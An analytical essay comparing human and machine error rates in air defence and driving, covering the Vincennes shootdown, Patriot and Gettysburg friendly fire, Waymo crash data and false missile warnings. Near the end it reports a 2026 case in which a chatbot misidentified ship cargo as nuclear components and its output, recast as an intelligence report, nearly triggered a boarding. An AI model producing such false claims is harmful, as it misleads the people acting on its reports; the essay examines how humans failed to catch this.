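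Investigators for the Navy and Congress attributed the mistake mainly to human error, including stress. They described it as "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit. On this view, the crew mistook the aircraft for an attacker because they expected an Iranian air attack.

Ding gives more weight to the display in *Machine Failing*. The Aegis screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in his head, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. In the 1970s he pushed for an altitude-trend indicator, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the written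 requirements and then returned for a single meeting of a few hours, which left little chance to improve the display.

The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with 4131, which another American ship, the *Sides*, had entered. Aegis gave no warning of the change. When someone on the *Vincennes* asked about 4474 moments later, the computer had already given that number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who read that aircraft's altitude would have seen a real descent.

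Someone may instead have read the aircraft's range as its altitude. The distance to an approaching aircraft keeps falling even while the aircraft climbs.

Either mix-up could have produced the false report without any crew bias. An altitude-trend indicator would have helped if the crew was looking at the right aircraft but reading the wrong number. If the crew had looked up the landing aircraft instead, the indicator would have made things worse by confirming the descent. Preventing that mistake required an alert that a track number had changed, which Ding thinks Aegis should have provided.

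The display only partly explains the error. A crew that doubted the attack might have rechecked a surprising altitude, while one that expected it had less reason to. Expectation can thus keep a crew from correcting a mistake, even if a confusing screen caused it. Some later studies reject collective bias as an explanation and blame too much information and awkward displays, but the accident alone can't show how much each factor contributed. To separate them, researchers would have to have calm and alarmed crews identify the same aircraft, with and without the better display.

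Training may have hidden how often operators err. A General Accounting Office report, released three weeks after the shootdown but based on earlier interviews, criticised the Aegis tests as unrealistic. Threats came from a predictable area, and crews knew an attack was about to begin when they saw aircraft leave the test range. They could often predict the attack's direction, timing and type. An error rate measured in such tests would understate the rate in a crowded strait where the next aircraft might be an airliner.

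The ship's officers also varied in how well they used the system. A *Newsweek* investigation reported that the tactical officer who directed the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a fellow officer, used his screen to stick notes on.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

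A Kuwaiti fighter soon became the main suspect, although the term "air defences" had suggested a missile battery on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with a preliminary inquiry, reported that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft. Ryan writes in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time.

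No official finding appears to have confirmed this account. Kuwait opened its own investigation, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. More than three months after the shootdown, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still called the claim about a single fighter uncorroborated. On 5 October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire. It cited only CENTCOM's original report and gave no cause.

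A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found the incident "perplexing". He said a pilot on an air-defence mission should first send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, go and look at the aircraft. In his view, even a silent transponder doesn't justify shooting at an aircraft that has shown no hostile intent. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and inferred from the crews' survival that small heat-seeking missiles were fired from behind. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF equipment switched on.

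The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba the day before. In an interview on Iranian state television in June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed they had flown two F-5 jets into Kuwait below 50 feet, bombed an American base and caused the confusion that led to the shootdown. Binnie reports this only as their claim. If it is true, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been looking for enemy jets as well as slow drones, which would make the mistake easier to understand.

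If one pilot did shoot down all three aircraft, the pilot repeated a mistake much as a program does. A pilot who has decided that a group of aircraft is hostile will judge the second and third by the same belief, so the three shots weren't separate errors. If the chance of one mistaken shot is one in 100, the chance of three independent mistakes in a row is one in a million. With THERP's high level of dependence, it is about one in 400.

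This weakens the contrast between single human slips and repeated software failures but does not remove it. The pilot could repeat his mistake only until he ran out of missiles or realised what he had done. His false belief could mislead only pilots who had seen the same aircraft or heard his reports, while a defect in the fighters' software could mislead every pilot who encountered the conditions that triggered it. But people can also spread a false belief by radio. Several members of the *Vincennes* crew reported that the airliner was descending, possibly because they had all relied on the same wrong track number.

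An error rate cannot be calculated from the Kuwait case. By 3 March, 200 fighters had taken part in the American operation and made 2,000 strikes, but nobody has published how many times Kuwaiti pilots correctly identified an aircraft. Nor can a rate be calculated from the region's other friendly-fire loss of an American fighter within 15 months, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024.

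### What the "human error" percentages count

When no one has counted the opportunities for error, people often cite the share of accidents that involve human error instead of an error rate. The best-known figures are 94% for road crashes and 70 to 80% for aviation accidents, and both seem like strong reasons to replace people with machines.

The road figure comes from a 2015 summary by Santokh Singh for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Investigators had examined 5,470 American crashes from 2005 to 2007 and given each a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the last event in the chain leading to the crash. They assigned it to the driver in about 94% of cases and to the vehicle in about 2%. Singh warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

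The last event before a crash is usually something a driver did or failed to do, because the driver controls the car. If a driver on worn tyres brakes too late at a badly marked junction, the critical reason may be the late braking, though better road markings or new tyres would also have prevented the crash. If every car drove itself, the critical reason would almost always be the vehicle, even if crashes became very rare.

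In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, used data from the same crash survey to estimate that driverless cars would avoid only about a third of the crashes if they merely saw better than people and were never drunk, asleep or ill. Many of the other crashes involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions. A driverless car would avoid those only if its makers programmed it to be more cautious than its passengers might like.

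The aviation figure is even broader. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who developed a widely used system for classifying the causes of aviation accidents, attributed 70 to 80% of accidents "at least in part" to human error. That includes accidents in which an engine fails and the pilot responds badly. The classification also depends on the investigators' judgment. The NTSB considers the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash partly human error, but the Ethiopian bureau does not.

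Investigators who look mainly at the crew will tend to find the crew's mistakes. Ding points out in *Machine Failing* that the official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times and the operators' experience nearly 20 times, but never mentions RCA.

Even a perfect classification of accidents would leave out the ones that people prevented. Suppose an airline's equipment develops a dangerous fault on 1,000 of a million flights. The pilots handle all but 10 of these faults, and those 10 cause accidents. The pilots also cause 40 accidents themselves, so human error accounts for 80% of the 50 accidents. If the airline replaces the pilots with an automatic system that never makes a pilot's mistakes but can handle only half of the equipment faults, those 40 accidents will disappear, but accidents from equipment faults will rise from 10 to 500. To do no worse than the pilots,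 the system would have to handle 950 of the 1,000 faults.

These numbers are invented, and a good enough machine could pass that test. To tell whether it would, one needs to know both the 80% figure and how often people prevent accidents, which accident statistics don't record.

Removing the operator doesn't eliminate human error, because engineers still write the requirements, technicians maintain the equipment, and commanders decide where to use it. The mistake that causes a failure may come earlier, as it did with MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

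### Noticing that something is wrong

People are most useful when a situation falls outside the instructions. A classifier has to pick one of its labels, but a person can say they don't know what an object is and look for information the machine wasn't programmed to use.

In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 exploded shortly after take-off from Singapore, damaging the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The flight computer gave the pilots a long series of warnings and procedures. Some of the procedures involved moving fuel between tanks, but the crew chose not to follow them because they had learned that fuel was leaking from the wing and suspected that the transfer system was damaged. They landed safely with all 469 people on board. They had almost two hours to work out what was wrong, compared with about four minutes for the *Vincennes* crew.

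Four minutes can be enough time for someone to have doubts. David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*, later said that he had watched Flight 655 on his own ship's equipment and judged that it was no threat. He was astonished to hear that the crew of the *Vincennes* intended to fire, but he did not try to stop them because he assumed that the crew of a cruiser with Aegis must know something he didn't.

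## Whether the two error rates can be compared

Showing that machines err less often than people requires counting the mistakes each makes, counting the occasions when each could have made one, and deciding which mistakes to attribute to the machine. All three steps are hard in air defence, even for a war that several official bodies investigated.

### Two aircraft in 11 engagements

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, these shootdowns accounted for two of 11 launches, or 18%.

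Eleven launches are too few to pin down the rate. With two mistakes in 11 launches, the 95% confidence interval, or the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 2% to 52%. If the true rate were 2.3%, two or more mistakes would occur in 11 launches only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 51.8%, two or fewer would be equally rare. This record could have come from a system that hits an ally anywhere from once in 40 launches to once in every two.

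The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and two firings at coalition aircraft. That matches the total of 11 but not the word "launches", because a battery can fire more than one interceptor in an engagement. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, also counted 11 engagements, all by American units. Yet one briefing to the Board's task force was titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", so there may have been at least 15 volleys. Two mistakes in 15 volleys would be an error rate of 13%, with an interval from about 2% to 40%.

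The rate changes far more if every friendly aircraft a battery tracked counts as an opportunity for error. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units "in the millions". If all 60 units had seen every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million observations. The table uses an assumed total of two million.

| What counts as an opportunity | Number | Mistaken shootdowns | 95% interval |
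|---|---|---|---|
| An engagement | 11 | 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 44 to 1 in 2 |
| A coalition flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| A Patriot unit observing a coalition aircraft | 2 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 million to 1 in 280,000 |

The last interval is probably too narrow because it treats the observations as independent, when two batteries with the same software may well misjudge the same aircraft.

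A pilot who has to fly past Patriot batteries needs to know the risk per flight. An officer considering a recommendation to fire needs to know how often such shots hit allies, which is closer to the rate per engagement. But the rate per engagement also depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2%, with the same software and crews.

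The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between the Patriots and people. Suppose fighter pilots observe 1,000 aircraft, fire at 50 and hit two friendly ones. Their error rate is 4% per attack, which is better than the Patriots' 18%, but one in 500 per aircraft observed, which is far worse than the Patriots' one in a million.

Misses are just as hard to count. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriots engaged nine. Four of the others were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not officially explain the remaining nine, but implied that at least three were on harmless paths. The Patriots therefore failed to engage 9 of 18 missiles if all those within range are counted, or 6 of 15 if the three harmless ones are excluded. The Defense Science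 Board counted only ballistic missiles that threatened the defended areas, and by that count the Patriots missed none.

### What a clean record can prove

Colonel Charles Anderson, chief of staff of the Army's air and missile defence command, wrote that the nine successful interceptions meant critics' concerns "should be forever silenced". A short record without failures proves much less than that. If *p* is the chance of failure in one trial and the trials are independent, then:

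chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The shortcut is rough with only nine trials, but solving the equation exactly gives 28%. A system that failed against one missile in four would still have a 7.5% chance of destroying all nine. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claimed that all nine missiles were destroyed, whereas the Defense Science Board was sure of eight and called the ninth a probable success.

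A manufacturer needs about 300 trials without a mistake to support a claim that its software misidentifies fewer than 1% of targets. Patriot batteries would need 27 wars like the 2003 Iraq war to accumulate that many engagements. If the software makes one mistake, the manufacturer needs about 470 trials, and if it makes two, about 630.

It takes even more trials to show that the machine errs less often than people, since the human rate is also an estimate. If crews err in 1% of engagements and the software in 0.5%, a test needs about 4,700 engagements from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Engineers could quickly run the software through that many simulated engagements, but testing crews on the same scenarios would take far longer. The result would apply to combat only as far as the simulation resembled it.

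For the most critical systems, such as flight controls, designers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, they would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this. Running continuously, one copy would take about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli, the NASA researchers who doubted that separately written programs fail independently, concluded that testing could not establish such low rates.

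Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *T* hours without failing. For this observer:

chance of another t hours without failure = T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An observer would need 99,000 failure-free hours to be 99% confident about the next 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from models of a program's structure, but thought it usually could not make up for having too few failure-free hours. Their argument concerns what engineers can prove about a program, which may still be as reliable as its makers hope.

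### When old evidence stops counting

The 3/n rule assumes that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next and that future use will resemble the trials. A software update can make the first assumption false. If an army updates its batteries' software every two months and fights 50 engagements between updates, no version will accumulate the 300 trials needed to support a 1% claim. Most of the old evidence sometimes still applies when engineers change only a small part of the program, but the Patriot's clock defect came from a change to only some parts of its software.

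An enemy can make the second assumption false without changing the software. Suppose a program fails whenever a drone approaches in a particular way, which happens by chance in one encounter in 10,000. A test of 3,000 encounters has a 74% chance of never including that approach, in which case the testers would correctly conclude that the failure rate under test conditions was below 0.1%. An enemy who discovered the weakness and used that approach in half of their attacks would raise the failure rate to 50%.

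Evidence about people goes out of date too. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) described Patriot units as turbulent, with soldiers rarely staying in one position long enough to become experts. An error rate measured one year may therefore describe a crew that has left by the next. But crew members leave at different times, whereas an update can change the software in every battery within days.

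### One accident under several headings

The Patriot shootdowns could enter a database under several headings, depending on where the investigators stopped:

| Where the inquiry stops | How the accident counts |
|---|---|
| Operators who trusted a wrong label | Crew error |
| Trainers who taught routine drills and trust in the system | Training failure |
| Software that mistook aircraft for missiles | Software defect |
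| IFF equipment that performed poorly | Equipment failure |
| Weak links between batteries and other units | Communications failure |

Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to study the accidents, was concerned about the operators' "lack of vigilance". Hawley's team pointed out that a series of earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem and the operators' training did not cover it. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because in one sense they had done what the Army trained them to do.

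The Defense Science Board pointed to the IFF equipment, poor communications, and procedures and software badly suited to a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It acknowledged that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

If investigators attribute both accidents only to the operators, the human error rate is 2 in 11 engagements and the machine error rate is zero. If they attribute both only to the software, the rates are reversed. If they record both causes, each rate is 2 in 11, though there were only two accidents. An army could not tell from any of these rates how many accidents it would prevent by removing the operators or correcting the software.

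Blame can also shift after the first inquiry. The US Navy initially blamed the crew for the *McCain* collision, but *Machine Failing* quotes a Navy review that criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment. A database compiled from early reports could therefore list more crew errors than one based on later reviews.

Some errors may have no one recorded as responsible. Bo cites the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame a commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander blames the analyst's information. People may also judge human and machine errors differently. Bo points to medical research in which people were less tolerant of errors when AI made them, so a military might record a machine's mistake in circumstances where it would excuse a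 soldier's.

Armies count friendly-fire incidents, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how often soldiers had to tell friend from enemy. The Federation of American Scientists summarised a US Army study of incidents from September 2001 to March 2008, which included 40 serious accidents that killed 30 of the Army's own people. The study named human error as a primary cause of many incidents, but the error rate can't be calculated without the number of times soldiers made that judgement in those years.

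An army can compare outcomes without deciding whether software or a person caused each error. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, recommended that UN talks on autonomous weapons focus on reducing inadvertent engagements rather than on processes such as human control. An army could count inadvertent engagements by batteries that fire automatically and by similarly placed batteries where an officer approves each shot.

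### Driverless taxis and human drivers

The best measured comparison of this kind between machines and people comes from driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers over 56.7 million miles through January 2025 (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025).

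The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human crash rates were estimates based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Of the 11 crash types compared, crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Waymo's rate for these was 96% lower for crashes with any reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle.

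Waymo was not significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types. This is weak evidence for the rare types, because there may have been too few crashes to reveal a difference. Deaths are even harder to compare. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, by the 3/n rule, that its death rate was lower. That is more than four times the distance in the study.

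Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Their main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers read the companies' reports and judged that a reasonable person would probably have told the police about only 22% of 736 crashes.

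For Waymo's driverless cars, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. If the 22% share also held for these cars, counting every reported crash would have raised their rate to about 5.8 per million and made them look worse than human drivers.

The results also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. An army should be at least as cautious about applying results from one region to another as these differences suggest we should be with cities.

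The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. For driving, it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Similarly, a weapon could outperform an exhausted crew but not a rested one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which changing the cars in the benchmark made little difference. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

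Waymo's advantage over human drivers has lasted as its service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Waymo reports an 82% reduction over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, or 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company presumably changed its software many times between the two figures, so old evidence may still be useful after an update. But the later figure is Waymo's own and covers more cities, and an average over many versions could hide one that performed badly.

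These results do not describe driverless cars in general. IIHS notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish them. The researchers found 50 crashes serious enough to count for Cruise and ten for Zoox, two other driverless-car companies, but could not calculate rates for either without their mileage.

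### What war lacks

Waymo's cars meet pedestrians, junctions and other vehicles millions of times, so even fairly rare crashes add up to a usable count. Patriot batteries engaged only 11 targets in an entire war. They tracked aircraft far more often, but calculating an error rate from those tracks would require finding out which labels were wrong, including those that did not lead to a shot.

Crashes on public roads are also hard to hide, and regulators collect reports of them. Waymo (2025) publishes files that let outsiders repeat its calculations. Militaries keep most such data secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriots is classified, and its public summary gives only the totals.

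Other drivers are careless, but few of them study Waymo's software for ways to make it crash, as an enemy would study a weapon's. Traffic next month will probably resemble traffic this month, so Waymo's past performance is a fair guide to its future performance.

Training exercises can supply some of the repeated trials that combat doesn't. The organisers know which aircraft are friendly, so they can check whether each one was identified correctly. The Defense Science Board wrote that the Patriots' identification friend or foe (IFF) system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, so useful evidence existed before the war. Exercises can't reproduce every enemy deception or the fear a crew feels in combat, but they can show that a system fails even without those conditions.

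### The data armed forces would have to publish

To make the comparison possible, armed forces would have to publish counts from both exercises and combat, using the same definitions for people and machines:

- how many friendly, civilian and enemy objects each system tracked, and for how many hours it operated;
- how many it labelled wrongly, including errors that someone corrected before a shot;
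- how many threats it failed to detect or engage;
- what the machine recommended, what the operator did, and which of them was right;
- the software version, operating mode, warning time, weather and any jamming or deception;
- the crew's training and how long they had been awake;
- how investigators established what each object really was, and every cause they found for each error.

Comparing the two error rates would require the same counts for crews working without the machine's recommendations, preferably on the same recorded tracks. Otherwise the rates might differ only because people had received the harder cases.

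Publishing all the secret records would help an enemy find the conditions in which a particular software version failed most often. An independent body with access to the records could instead publish totals after a delay, leaving out the software versions and the details of individual failures. Outsiders could then calculate the error rates and how uncertain they are, though they would have to trust the body's judgment about which cases were comparable.

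None of this is possible unless batteries record what they track, which American commanders decided against in 1991.

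## Accidents in which a person could have stopped the machine

Without such records, nobody can calculate how often people catch a machine's mistakes in war, but individual cases can show what helped or hindered them. In each case below, a computer gave people wrong information about a threat or a target, and somebody had a chance to question it before anyone fired.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

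On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack. Missiles from submarines could have arrived in about ten minutes, and missiles from the Soviet Union in about thirty.

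NORAD officers contacted the sites that received data directly from the early-warning satellites and radars. None had detected a launch, and about six minutes after the warning began, the officers concluded that it was false. By then fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war had taken off without him on board.

Data from an exercise had entered the live warning computer. The people who wrote the exercise had meant the attack to look convincing, so studying the screen more closely would probably not have helped. The officers found the error because they could bypass the computer and check the sensors that supplied it.

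The false warning of 3 June 1980 was easier to doubt. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip began turning some zeros into twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more 18 seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines.

Officers at Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD, whose own equipment showed no attack. The numbers also changed in ways that made no sense, and the screens at different command posts did not match. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

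Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warnings and reported in October 1980. Over 18 months, the system had produced about 150 alarms serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. None led to a launch. By the 3/n rule, no launches in 150 alarms is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% per alarm, or about two failures a year. The true risk of a mistaken launch was probably far lower, since officers who mistook a false alarm for an attack would still have had to convince the president.

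### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite report of an American missile launch, followed by reports of four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Petrov could not check his warning as NORAD's officers had checked theirs. Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would have picked up real ones only later in their half-hour flight. Waiting for the radars would have used up much of the time Soviet leaders had to respond.

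He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five of its roughly one thousand land-based missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later showed that nothing was coming. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. The independent evidence that proved him right arrived after he had decided, so the case shows good judgment more than a reliable check. Another officer could have looked at the same screen and passed on the warning. Petrov thought his training as an engineer had made him more willing to doubt the computer than his colleagues were.

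It is unclear how close this came to war. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, when both governments were unusually suspicious of each other.

### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military had begun planning an operation because of it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

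According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the error began when an analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence, public information and details from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report, which went out across the military.

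Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

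The manifest and the signals intelligence existed before the chatbot processed them, so anyone with access could have compared them with its conclusion. The second use of AI made that less likely because it put the chatbot's guess in the format of ordinary intelligence, and the people who received it treated it as such. A commander who knew that the claim came from a chatbot might have asked for the manifest much sooner.

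Time was less of a problem than in the missile warnings, because a ship needs days to cross a sea. The officials could probably have delayed the boarding by some hours without losing the ship. It is unclear what made them look again. If a routine check caught the false report, it did so very late, when aircraft were already flying. If they looked again only because someone happened to become suspicious, the next false report may get through.

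The story depends on anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command that supplied the intelligence answered CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

One source told CNN that chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to write and share reports faster. Officials cited by the Hindustan Times said there is no single standard for checking what AI systems produce.

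### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crews of the Patriot batteries in Iraq had far less time. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew therefore believed that a missile was heading towards them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

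The crew sent an IFF query and got no friendly reply. They treated this as a sign of an enemy, though it was only weak evidence. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which published its inquiry in 2004, thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes.

The crew's best independent evidence would have come from other units, which had a wider view of the airspace and could have told them that allied aircraft were returning along that route. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

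It also criticised the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The definition covered many such weapons from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat, and a descending jet could fit the definition. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and had not covered false alarms enough.

After the Tornado was lost, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until a person had made the launcher ready. This should have prevented the software from firing on its own, but on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

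Scharre reconstructs this second accident in *Army of None* (2018). The screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The battery's computer was still set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft.

A person was formally in the loop, since the battery could not have fired without the officer's order. But the order was to get ready, and the officer may not have realised that it would also fire the missiles. To give him a real choice, the Army would have needed a separate step in which someone approved firing at a particular track.

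He also needed a way to find out whether the missile was real. A radar elsewhere might have shown that nothing was there, and American satellites could detect the heat of a large missile launch. But the Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot batteries and other units were poor. The Army had added a person to the process but had given him little evidence beyond the battery's own label.

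### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' account of the Navy's investigation.

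The jets were returning from a mission against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships. On the *Gettysburg*, they were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's two main electronic ways to recognise them were IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share information, including their own positions.

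Link 16 often failed and had become noticeably worse in the weeks before the accident. On the night of the accident, it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shooting. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it. Investigators found that the crew nevertheless had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

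A rough calculation shows how much this belief could matter. Suppose that one in 20 approaching objects is hostile, and that hostile objects never answer an IFF query. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fails to answer, a silent object has about a 98% chance of being hostile. If one in five fails to answer, the chance is only about 21%. A crew that assumes the first failure rate when the second is true will be nearly certain that it should fire, even though most silent objects are friendly.

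The crew of the *Gettysburg* could also have called the carrier, the *Truman*, to check which aircraft had landed. People on the cruiser wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft were back. Several things had already caused confusion. Commanders had reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors about it. The air defence plan had not reached every unit, and some radio messages from the night's operations went unacknowledged.

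According to Marine Corps Times, at 11:25 p.m. the strike group's legal adviser saw "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement.

An immediate order might not have saved the first jet, because both missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26. The delay was more dangerous for the third Super Hornet and any other returning aircraft, because the *Gettysburg* could have fired again during those five minutes, while people elsewhere in the group already suspected that it was shooting at its own side.

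The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a much narrower account. It blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group, and doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. An admiral quoted in the summary spoke of the need to keep investing in people.

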